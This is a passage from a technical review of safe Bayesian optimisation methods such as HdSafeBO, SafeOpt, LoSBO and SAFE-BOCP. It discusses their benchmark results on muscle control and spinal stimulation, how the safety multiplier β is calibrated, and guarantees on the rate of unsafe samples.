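HdSafeBO scores much higher than random sampling, which would need roughly 20,000 samples to reach 3.96 on average. Its advantage in safety is much smaller. The safe fraction of 0.81 has a standard error of 0.02, so it is only about two standard errors above the base rate. The 30% fall in cumulative violation is more convincing. If the safe fraction also leaves out the initial samples, HdSafeBO took about 57 unsafe samples out of 300, compared with 68 for random sampling.

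The most informative comparison is with CONFIG, which in these experiments used the same optimistic test, β and Thompson sampling as HdSafeBO, but no trust region. It did no better than chance in the shared embedding, so a relaxed constraint and an embedding were not enough by themselves.

The closest rival to HdSafeBO is SCBO, which *Scalable Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) introduced to extend the trust-region method TuRBO to problems with constraints. SCBO centres its trust region on the best safe sample or, if it has none, on the sample with the smallest constraint violation. It draws random functions from the models of f and the constraints, and picks the best-scoring candidate that satisfies the drawn constraints (*Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization*, 2025).

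A candidate with a 30% probability of safety therefore passes SCBO's test in about 30% of draws but always passes HdSafeBO's test with β = 2. SCBO had an embedding and a trust region but reached only 3.15. HdSafeBO's looser test could explain some of the remaining gap, but probably not much. With a base rate of 0.77, SCBO's draws rule out about a quarter of the unexplored candidates, and removing a quarter of 1,000 random candidates lowers the expected best score by less than 0.1. The two algorithms may also differ in how they update the box and scale their readings, and the published comparison doesn't separate these effects.

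No strict method worked properly in this test. Wei and colleagues attribute SafeOpt's failure to the sparse grid of candidates, which is a weakness of its search and not of strict safety. Kirschner and colleagues designed LineBO so that it can run SafeOpt along each line. With a correct model and a pessimistic test at β = 2, at least 97.7% of LineBO's samples would have been safe. Only 78% were, so either the tested version lacked such a test or its model was badly wrong.

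### Turning a bottle with 55 muscles

In the largest experiment, a simulated hand had to turn a bottle upright and hold it there. The controller was a table of weights that converted 65 observations into commands for 55 muscles, so it had 55 × 65 = 3,575 parameters. The safety function measured how fast the bottle fell when it dropped, and the limit was the average speed under random controllers. If those speeds were spread evenly around their average, about half of random controllers were safe.

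None of the baselines improved its score when searching all 3,575 parameters. Wei and colleagues then gave them the same embedding as HdSafeBO, which used PCA to reduce the 55 muscles to five synergies, or fixed patterns of muscles that work together. The controller then needed 5 × 65 = 325 parameters. In this smaller space, SCBO and LineBO still never achieved a positive reward. The other baselines learned more slowly than HdSafeBO and took more unsafe samples on average over 50 runs. Some learned to drop the bottle gently, which was safe under this definition and avoided the penalty for holding it at the wrong angle.

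The embedding made the task manageable, but the sample count excludes the data used to build it. To obtain the synergies, Wei and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent for 150,000 time steps, then recorded 1,000 episodes of its muscle activity, which gave 107,439 data points. This is easy to do in a simulator. On a real arm, the preparation could require far more samples than HdSafeBO saves, and HdSafeBO's safety test would not apply to any of them.

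In *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) raise this objection to learned embeddings in general. They need to handle parameters that each robot or vehicle cannot observe, but they have no earlier data from which to learn an embedding.

Five synergies may also be too few. *MyoChallenge 2025* (2026) analysed a controller that had learned to take penalty kicks. Fifty components explained 95% of the variation in its 292 muscle signals, but the paper concluded that this kind of analysis may underestimate how many dimensions good control requires. *Scalable Exploration for High-Dimensional Continuous Control via Value-Guided Flow* (2026) trained a simulated body with 700 muscle–tendon units to walk, run and dance ballet without reducing the dimensions. That method explores by reinforcement learning in simulation, so it doesn't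 show that a search limited to a few hundred samples could work without an embedding.

### Spinal stimulation, simulated and real

The stimulation experiments had only 17 parameters, the states of 16 electrode contacts and a current. Wei and colleagues converted each setting into a 52 × 14 pixel image of the electric field, which the autoencoder compressed into 16 numbers. The embedding saved only one parameter. Its main benefit was to replace a choice among separate electrode patterns with a continuous space where similar fields lie close together.

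The goal was selectivity, or activating one leg muscle while leaving the others at rest. In a simulation based on 218,000 precomputed configurations, nearly half of which were safe, HdSafeBO found the most selective settings for two muscles and had the fewest violations. It also beat two methods that ignored safety and searched random projections of the settings. HdSafeBO's selectivity was 0.26 for one muscle, against 0.23 and 0.24 for these methods, and 0.22 for the other muscle, against 0.19 for both methods. Wei and colleagues suggest that the learned embedding gave HdSafeBO the advantage, although the margins are small and the methods started from different initial samples.

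With the paraplegic patient, 132 trials of standard stimulation patterns supplied the initial data. Another 504 trials followed over a month. HdSafeBO chose 441 of them and therapists chose the rest. Each trial delivered 800 milliseconds of stimulation at 10 Hz, after which the patient and the therapists rated its safety. The selectivity index for muscle i was

μᵢ / ( 1 + Σ μⱼ ),

where μᵢ is the normalised response of that muscle and the sum covers the other seven muscles. The index is 1 if only the target responds fully and 0.125 if all eight do. Before the search, three of the four muscle groups in the left leg had values between 0.10 and 0.14. HdSafeBO improved the index for seven of the eight muscles.

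The patient and therapists rated three of HdSafeBO's settings as unsafe. These caused large leg movements but no pain or injury. Three out of 441 is a rate of 0.7%, and if the trials were independent with a constant risk, a true rate of up to about 2% would fit the data. A guarantee of α = 0.023 would have allowed up to 431 unsafe trials out of 441 on average, so it cannot explain the good safety record.

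A more likely explanation is that the researchers had restricted the electrode patterns to those consistent with clinical experience. Wei and colleagues say that this restriction limited the search, and warn that HdSafeBO could make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem. The study had no comparison group that received random patterns from the same restricted set, so nobody can tell how much the algorithm added to the patient's safety.

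The experiment also gives no direct evidence that the relaxed constraint saved samples. In the earlier experiment by Sui and colleagues, the strict algorithm StageOpt used 564 trials, none of them unsafe. HdSafeBO's search took a similar number of trials, but it covered eight muscles in turn and reused data from earlier muscles. The tasks differ too much to tell which constraint was more sample-efficient.

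Muscle responses are also well suited to optimisation because electrodes can record them immediately after each pulse. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* simulated treatments with small effects, which are typical of neurology and psychiatry. Standard Bayesian optimisation performed poorly because it oversampled the edges of the parameter range, where its model was most uncertain. An optimistic safety test would not prevent this, because it approves settings more readily when the model is uncertain about them.

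Li, Wei and Sui later combined computer models of stimulation with an optimiser that recommends settings for specific leg movements, and tested the recommendations in the clinic. Because the same group did this work, it continues the patient trial rather than independently replicating it.

### Changing β and removing parts

Wei and colleagues repeated the bottle task with β set to 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Performance was similar throughout, and safety worsened at most slightly as β increased. The table gives the α that each value of β guarantees. It also gives the distance within which a single noise-free reading of −1 would exclude other settings, assuming a prior with mean 0, variance 1 and a squared exponential kernel with length scale ℓ.

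| β | Guaranteed α | Distance excluded by one bad reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.47ℓ |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.25ℓ |
| 8 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.12ℓ |
| 16 | 6 × 10⁻⁵⁸ | 0.06ℓ |

At β = 16, the test excludes almost nothing, and the guaranteed probability of safety is effectively zero. If HdSafeBO performs about as well at β = 16 as at β = 0, changing α within this range has little effect on the score or the safety of the samples.

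A second experiment seems to contradict this. When Wei and colleagues removed the safety test, HdSafeBO took more unsafe samples early in the run. But a test with β = 16 should be nearly the same as no test, particularly at the start, when σ is large. The test may still help near bad readings, where σ is small. Otherwise the difference may be partly chance, since the algorithm's results vary from run to run.

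Removing the trust region worsened both the scores and the safety because the algorithm explored too widely. This fits the stimulation example, where the box kept the next current close to a safe one even though the test allowed everything.

Neither experiment compares the relaxed constraint with a strict one. Removing the test drops the constraint altogether, and even β = 0, the strictest value, guarantees only α = 0.5. The experiments suggest that some attention to safety helps at the start, but they don't measure how many samples HdSafeBO saves by accepting a lower α.

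### Tests by other researchers

*Local Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (Jing, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses HdSafeBO as a baseline for its algorithm, LCBO. LCBO also searches locally, but without a trust region. It estimates the slopes of f and the constraints and moves in the direction that best improves f while reducing any violation. Each method had 1,000 samples per run, and each test had ten runs.

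The results for HdSafeBO were mixed. LCBO beat it on artificial functions of 25, 50 and 100 parameters. On the design of a stepped beam with 50 parameters, HdSafeBO stopped improving early. On a simulated running robot with 102 parameters, its median score roughly equalled LCBO's between 500 and 800 samples, but LCBO was more consistent and kept improving towards the end.

Jing and colleagues blame the trust region for much of the trouble such methods have near a safety limit. If the best setting lies on a curved limit, nearby candidates that would improve the score are often unsafe, and the safe ones don't improve it. Both count as failures, so the trust region shrinks even though better safe settings exist further along the limit. In a truss design problem with 25 parameters, SCBO's trust region shrank to its minimum size at least twice in every run, first after a median of 350 samples.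 HdSafeBO also counts both kinds of sample as failures, so it could have the same problem.

LCBO treats unsafe samples as useful information, and Jing and colleagues compared the methods only by their best safe score, not by how many unsafe samples each took. Their tests therefore independently check HdSafeBO's efficiency but not its safety.

Other recent work builds on SCBO. *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* changes how SCBO defines its box to help with problems where few settings are safe, and *MF-SCBO* (2026) extends SCBO to use evaluations that take fewer resources but are less accurate. Like SCBO, these methods are designed to find a safe final answer and do not set a threshold for each sample.

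### How much the relaxed constraint contributes

The evidence that it helps to search near the best setting is stronger than the evidence that it helps to relax the constraint. In an additional experiment, Wei and colleagues used each method to generate handwritten digits that were as thick as possible but still recognisable. The two methods that search locally, using trust regions, were HdSafeBO and SCBO, which scored 1.14 and 1.08. CONFIG and constrained expected improvement both scored 0.77. CONFIG's cumulative violation was 72, nearly four times HdSafeBO's 19, although the two methods test safety in similar ways.

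Trust regions can also help when there is no safety constraint. In a benchmark by Santoni, Raponi and colleagues, Bayesian optimisation with trust regions did particularly well across many functions, dimensions and sample budgets. However, *BO-Arena* found no benefit from adding trust regions to a model with suitably long length scales. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (Doumont, Fan and colleagues, 2025) matched the best existing methods with simple linear models on problems with 60 to 6,000 parameters. Some of HdSafeBO's advantage over the other methods may therefore come from their badly chosen models.

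The embedding barely helped the baselines in the synthetic test, where even SCBO gained only 0.2. In the bottle task, however, no baseline improved without it.

The relaxed constraint could still matter. In the synthetic test, a threshold α below the base rate of 0.77 lets the algorithm choose any unexplored setting in the box. Suppose instead α were 0.95 and one noise-free reading lay 2 above the safety limit. With a squared exponential kernel, the next sample would have to stay within about 1.1 length scales of that reading, or about 0.6 with α = 0.9995. With a length scale of only 0.05, this restriction could slow the search considerably at the start, when the box is wide. Once the box has shrunk, the stricter test might exclude much less.

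The number of samples saved by relaxing the constraint is therefore still unknown. Researchers could measure it by running HdSafeBO with the same embedding, trust region and initial data, changing only β from 2 to −1.64 (for α = 0.95) and to −3.29 (for α = 0.9995), and counting the samples each version needs to reach the same score.

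## When the stated probability is wrong

Comparing α = 0.95 with α = 0.9995 is meaningful only if the settings to which a model assigns a 95% probability of being safe are safe about 95% of the time. The hard constraint also depends on the model, because with noisy data it becomes a multiplier on the model's standard deviation. If the kernel or the noise level is wrong, an algorithm can satisfy either constraint according to the model and still harm patients far more often than the designer intended.

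### How often a multiplier of 2 fails

Fiedler and colleagues tested the popular choice β = 2 under favourable conditions. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 100 readings from each. They fitted a Gaussian process to each data set, using the kernel that had produced the functions, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the predicted mean everywhere. On average, a function left this band in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets.

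The standard deviation was 3,882, close to the maximum of about 4,450 for counts between 0 and 10,000 with that average. The band must therefore have failed nearly every time for some functions and hardly ever for most.

A function can leave the band without causing an unsafe sample. The readings were all taken between 0 and 1, but the check covered −2 to 2, so many failures probably occurred far from any data, where a safe algorithm would not go. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt with β = 2 and a correct Lipschitz constant. Across 100 functions, it broke the constraint in an average of 3.95% of runs, and on the worst function it did so in 2,862 of 10,000 runs.

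How bad this result is depends on what β = 2 is meant to guarantee. As a whole-run guarantee with δ = 0.01, it fails four times as often as allowed on average, and almost 29 times as often on the worst function. As a per-sample threshold, β = 2 corresponds to α = 0.977. If failures are independent, that threshold allows up to 37% of 20-sample runs, the length used in these tests, to include an unsafe sample, and the failure rate was below 37% even on the worst function.

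### Multipliers chosen by habit

Fiedler and colleagues know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a rigorous multiplier. They list published work that fixed the multiplier, β, at 2, 3 or 4. Those who used 2 include Berkenkamp and colleagues, whom Stenger and colleagues credit with introducing safe Bayesian optimisation to control and robotics in 2016.

Many guarantees that researchers describe as hard are therefore informal per-sample thresholds. If the Gaussian process is correct, β = 3 makes each sample safe with probability 0.9987, so a run of 100 samples has no violations with probability at least 0.87. With β = 4, that bound rises to 0.997. A multiplier chosen by habit can thus be strict enough for a short run, but only in the Bayesian sense.

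Other departures from the theory are harder to see. In *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026) tune mobile-network antennas, where one trial can take a day, and describe their method as maintaining formal safety guarantees. Before the first trial, the method adds ten data points from the model of the most similar antenna. This saves samples early on, but SafeOpt's proof covers only readings of the function being tuned, so the guarantee also depends on how similar the two antennas are.

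Choosing β by trial and error does not solve the problem. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a hard constraint rules out a tuning phase, because a crash during tuning also violates the constraint.

### What a rigorous multiplier costs

The direct fix is to compute β from the theory, which Fiedler and colleagues did for several values of the norm bound B. The table shows their results from 10,000 runs on each of 100 functions with a true norm of 10. Final performance is the recommended setting's margin above the safety limit, as a percentage of the best possible margin.

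| Algorithm | Runs that did not start | Runs with a violation | Same, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too large) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

The first and third rows differ only in the multiplier, so comparing them almost directly measures the effect of strictness. The rigorous version eliminated the violations, but its final performance was about six percentage points lower after the same number of samples, and nearly a third of its runs never made progress.

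In these tests, a single reading leaves a standard deviation of about 0.1 at the sampled setting. SafeOpt with β = 2 then subtracts 0.2 from the predicted mean. With B = 10 the multiplier is about 10.4, so it subtracts 1.0, and with B = 20 it subtracts 2.0. The seed must be above the limit by at least the amount subtracted before one reading can add anything to the safe set.

### Limits on slope and noise

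LoSBO avoided this loss because its safety check doesn't use β. In these tests, it subtracted only a noise bound of E = 0.02 from each reading. A wrong kernel cannot make LoSBO unsafe either, although its performance fell when the model's length scale was a fifth of the true one.

The noise in the tests never exceeded 0.01, so E was twice as large as safety required. Fiedler and colleagues doubled E to avoid false alarms. A safe setting at the limit can give a reading slightly below the limit, and on a real machine such a reading might trigger an emergency stop.

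In the stimulation example, suppose the noise never exceeds E = 0.1 and L = 1 per milliamp. The reading of 0.6 at 4 mA then adds 4.5 mA to LoSBO's safe set immediately, whereas SafeOpt needed about four more readings. If E is 0.2 instead, the same reading guarantees safety only up to 4.4 mA, just short of the next candidate. LoSBO uses each reading separately and cannot average out the noise, so repeating the trial would help only if it gave a higher reading. When the noise is large compared with the safety margin, LoSBO's safe set may hardly expand.

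The designer also has to know L, the limit on slope. Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers can interpret such a limit much more easily than a norm, and may already know one from experience. If they don't, they can't safely estimate it during the search, because the trials needed for the estimate would already have to be safe.

### Estimating the norm

Another fix is to estimate the norm bound B from data. Readings can show that B is too small. In the stimulation model, for example, a true safety value of 1.5 at any setting implies a norm of at least 1.5. But no finite set of readings can show that B is large enough, because g may change sharply between readings.

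Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* that existing methods for estimating an upper bound are either heuristic or have guarantees that hold only on average over random functions. The second kind is therefore no longer frequentist. Replacing a cautious guess of 20 with the correct 10 can save many samples, but estimating too low is dangerous, as the second row of the table shows. A related approach learns the whole prior from similar tasks, but Zhang and colleagues note that it has no formal safety guarantee.

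### Simulated noise

Most rigorous multipliers are valid only if large measurement errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution of known spread, and if that spread is the same at every setting. Neither is certain on a real machine. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, instead assume that a computer can draw noise values from the correct distribution, but they still assume that the norm is known.

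Before each real trial, the algorithm draws a batch of simulated noise values and takes the largest as its noise bound. With one unknown function and the paper's settings, it needs 71 draws for the first sample and 158 for the hundredth. With ε̄ₜ as the bound for sample t, the multiplier is at most

β = B + √( (ε̄₁² + … + ε̄ₜ²) / s² ),

where s² is the noise variance in the Gaussian process.

The simulated draws require no real trials, but the larger multiplier, β, can increase the number needed. With B = 10 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, β would be about 39 after 100 samples. The formula that Fiedler and colleagues used gives between 13.9 and 31.6, depending on how closely related the readings are. The more general method is therefore likely to need more samples when the noise is ordinary. The paper's own test with ordinary noise didn't show this because the noise never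 exceeded 0.001 and barely affected β.

In a second test, the noise had heavy tails and grew with the setting. A standard method sampled unsafe settings, and the new one did not. The standard method assumed a noise level of 0.00001, while the typical noise at a setting of 0.5 was about 0.1. The test shows that assuming far too little noise is dangerous, but it doesn't separate that error from the effect of the heavy tails. The new method also tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 trials without a safety violation.

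### Simulated functions

The 2026 paper by Tokmak and colleagues replaces the norm bound or Lipschitz constant with the assumption that a computer can draw random functions from the distribution that produced g. The algorithm subtracts simulated noise from the readings, adjusts each draw to fit the result, and takes the lowest and highest values among the draws at each setting as its pessimistic and optimistic estimates. The distribution doesn't have to be Gaussian, so a designer who expects sudden jumps in g can include them.

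In one example with 1,000 settings, the basic theory required 21,338 draws. A refinement that counts how many draws determine the band needed only 674 in its final round. The draws are simulations, not trials, and their effect on the search depends on how low the lowest one lies. If the values at a setting are normally distributed, the lowest of 674 draws averages about 3.1 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 21,338 about 4.0. The band should therefore require about as many samples as a fixed β of 3 or 4, and far fewer than a multiplier based on a norm of 10.

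The guarantee is also weaker than one that covers the whole run. In the paper's experiments, the band contains the true functions with probability 0.9 for each sample. Over the 20 trials of tuning a real rotating pendulum's controller, the union bound therefore gives no whole-run guarantee, but no trial broke the limits. The 0.9 probability covers every candidate setting at once, so the risk at the one setting the algorithm tries is normally much smaller than 0.1.

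All of this still depends on the chosen distribution of functions, and Tokmak and colleagues leave the effects of choosing the wrong distribution for future work.

### Correcting β by feedback

Zhang and colleagues take the opposite approach with SAFE-BOCP, which assumes nothing about g. In exchange, the designer has to tolerate a violation rate ρ above zero. The algorithm counts violations and becomes more cautious when there are too many. The idea comes from online conformal prediction, which widens or narrows a model's error margins according to how often the model has been wrong.

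With noiseless safety readings, each trial gives an error signal eₜ, which is 1 if the sample was unsafe and 0 if it was safe. A running score D records whether there have been too many errors:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + η(eₜ − r).

The step size η determines how strongly one trial changes the score, and r is an internal target slightly below ρ. The score then sets the multiplier for the next trial. Let c be the score after replacing any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. The multiplier is

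βₜ = Φ⁻¹( (1 + c) / 2 ),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the p-quantile of the standard normal distribution. The algorithm may sample any setting with μ − βₜσ ≥ 0, as well as the seed set.

Since Φ(β) is the per-sample threshold α, the formula sets α to (1 + c)/2. SAFE-BOCP is therefore a per-sample rule whose threshold varies between 0.5 and 1. When D reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the algorithm has to return to the seed set.

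For a run of T samples that starts with a score of D₁, the internal target is

r = ( ρT − 1 − (1 − D₁)/η ) / (T − 1).

Suppose T = 50, ρ = 0.3, η = 2 and D₁ = 0. The run is allowed 15 unsafe samples, and r is 0.276. Each safe sample lowers the score by 0.55, and each unsafe one raises it by 1.45. The table shows how the run might start.

| Trial | Score before | α | β | Result | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
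| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | safe | −0.55 |
| 2 | −0.55 | 0.50 | 0 | unsafe | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.64 | safe | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.45 | unsafe | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 1 | ∞ | safe (seed) | 1.24 |
| 6 | 1.24 | 1 | ∞ | safe (seed) | 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.02 | | |

After the second failure, the algorithm spends two trials at the seed before it may explore again.

### Why the rate stays below ρ

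Adding up the updates over the whole run gives

U/T = r + (D_{T+1} − D₁) / (ηT),

where U is the number of unsafe samples. The violation rate can therefore be high only if the final score is high. But once the score reaches 1, the algorithm samples only the seed set, so every trial is safe and the score falls. The score can exceed 1 only through a single failure that occurs while it is still below 1, and that failure adds η(1 − r). The final score is therefore less than 1 + η(1 − r). Substituting this limit for the final score makes the right side equal to ρ, because Zhang and colleagues chose r for that purpose.

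The proof doesn't require the Gaussian process to be accurate. An inaccurate model reduces sample efficiency rather than safety, because the algorithm has to keep returning to the seed set. If every setting outside the seed set were unsafe, the run in the example would include at most 15 unsafe trials and at least 35 repeats of settings from the seed set.

A very small ρ requires a long run. With η = 2 and a starting score of 0, the internal target r is positive only if ρT is greater than 1.5, so keeping the violation rate at or below 1% would require more than 150 samples. In a shorter run, the score would rise even after safe trials and permanently push the algorithm back towards the seed. If ρT is less than 1, a single failure exceeds the limit, and feedback can't prevent the first failure.

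### Noisy safety readings

Noise can make an unsafe sample look safe, so the version of SAFE-BOCP for noisy readings counts a sample as an error whenever its reading falls below a positive back-off level, not just below 0. The level is set so that the noise on a single reading exceeds it with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/T). With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm then counts every unsafe sample in a run of T samples as an error.

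For 25 samples and δ = 0.1, this probability is 0.0042. If the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, a reading has to be at least 0.26 to count as safe. The extra caution takes more samples, because the algorithm also counts many safe trials as errors. The seed should be well above the back-off level. Otherwise, its readings keep raising the score, and the algorithm may never leave it. The published proof does not account for these false alarms at the seed, but they only prolong the retreat, so the limit on truly unsafe samples still holds.

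The designer has to know how often large noise values occur. Zhang and colleagues show how to estimate this from recorded noise, but large values are rare, so a reliable estimate needs a lot of data. With 25 samples and δ = 0.1, their bound requires about 85,000 noise readings for 95% confidence in the estimate. It might be possible to collect that many from a sensor on an idle machine, but not from a patient.

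### How SAFE-BOCP compares with SafeOpt

SAFE-BOCP chooses samples the same way as SafeOpt, so comparing them isolates the effect of β on safety. Zhang and colleagues first tested both on a one-parameter problem with noiseless safety readings and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. With a correct model, 20 samples and ρ = 0.1, SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5% of the optimum and SafeOpt about 83%, so allowing two unsafe trials gained only about 1.5 percentage points.

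The gain was small partly because strict safety sacrificed little in this problem. The norm of g was only 1.69, so without noise SafeOpt can guarantee safety with β = 1.69. In the tests by Fiedler and colleagues, where the norm was 10, replacing the rigorous multiplier with 2 gained about six points.

Zhang and colleagues then gave both algorithms a kernel that was too smooth, with a length scale three times the true one. SafeOpt is supposed to sample no unsafe settings, but with this kernel more than 10% of its samples were unsafe. It found better settings than SAFE-BOCP in the 20-sample test, but only by breaking the constraint. SAFE-BOCP kept to ρ = 0.1 and reached 87.5% of the optimum, slightly more than with the correct kernel, perhaps because the smoother model allowed larger steps.

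In longer runs with ρ = 0.3 and the same wrong kernel, SAFE-BOCP levelled off at 97.5% of the optimum after 20 trials, while SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5% after 25. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.3 improved the final setting each time, because the algorithm ran fewer trials at the seed.

With noisy readings and a correct kernel, SafeOpt and SAFE-BOCP both met their targets, and their results differed by no more than 5%. With the wrong kernel, SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level, but SafeOpt did so only when the noise was large, because more noise raises its multiplier.

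Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated chemical reactor and in film recommendations, where a film counted as unsafe if the user rated it below 4 out of 5. Nobody knows the norm of a user's rating function, so they gave SafeOpt a guessed bound of B = 3. SafeOpt recommended some unsafe films, although its target was none, while SAFE-BOCP kept unsafe recommendations within each chosen rate over 100 recommendations per user.

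### What a limit on the rate leaves open

A limit on the rate of unsafe trials over the whole run does not protect the patient in the next trial. In the example with ρ = 0.3, if the first ten trials are all safe, the score falls to −5.5, and the next five trials can all be unsafe before the algorithm retreats to the seed. The first three of those failures leave β at 0, and the fourth raises α only to 0.64. If each trial involved a different patient, five people in a row could be harmed because the previous ten trials were safe.

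The error signal also arrives only after the harm has happened, so feedback works when the harm is a poor film recommendation or a mild side effect, but not when it is a seizure or a crash that destroys the robot.

A fixed per-sample threshold has the opposite weakness. It guarantees protection for each sample only if the model is correct. A designer could combine the two approaches by keeping β in SAFE-BOCP at or above, say, 1.64. The proof would still hold, because it depends only on the retreat to the seed. The algorithm would explore less freely after a series of safe trials, so it might need more samples.

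### Safety relative to another treatment

In medicine, a new treatment is often acceptable only if it is not much worse than the standard one. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, da Silva and Jensen, 2026) adapts SAFE-BOCP to this requirement. Nobody observes how a patient who received the new treatment would have done on the standard one, so even after a trial, the algorithm can't determine for certain whether the trial was safe.

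Their method estimates the missing outcome from earlier patients who received standard care. It trains a predictor on some of them and measures the prediction errors on the others. From these errors it computes an upper bound on how well the new patient would have done on standard care. The bound is too low with probability at most ε. The safety value is then

g = observed outcome − upper bound + tolerance.

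Suppose a new drug lowers a patient's blood pressure by 12 points, the upper bound on the reduction under standard care is 15 and the tolerance is 2. Then g is −1, and the algorithm counts the trial as unsafe. If standard care would have lowered the pressure by only 10 points, this is a false alarm. A smaller ε makes false alarms more common and requires more data. With ε = 0.01 and equally weighted patients, the second group must include at least 99 people for the bound to be finite.

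Since the bound sometimes misses a real violation, the feedback loop has to aim for a lower rate than ρ:

ρ′ = (ρ − ε) / (1 − ε).

With ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the new target is about 0.04. If the comparison involves four estimated outcomes, each with ε = 0.01, the target falls to about 0.01. The algorithm then uses standard care in more trials and learns less about the new treatment.

Avery and colleagues tested the method on a chemical reaction simulator and on film ratings, not on patients. It kept violations below the chosen rate, while Bayesian optimisation without a constraint far exceeded that rate. Few of the violations it counted were real. A version given the true outcome of the standard policy was less cautious and came closer to the chosen rate. When they raised the tolerance, the method fell back on the standard policy less often and found better settings.

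The guarantee assumes that the earlier patients are representative of the new ones in the trial. If the earlier patients come from a hospital with younger patients, for example, the method can give more weight to those who resemble the new ones, but the guarantee then depends on the weights being correct.

The paper's main theorem states that each sample is safe with probability at least 1 − ρ. Its proof relies on a result from Zhang and colleagues that limits only the fraction of unsafe samples over a run, so it doesn't establish this bound for each patient. Avery and colleagues themselves warn that controlling the violation rate is not enough for most high-risk uses, including medical ones.
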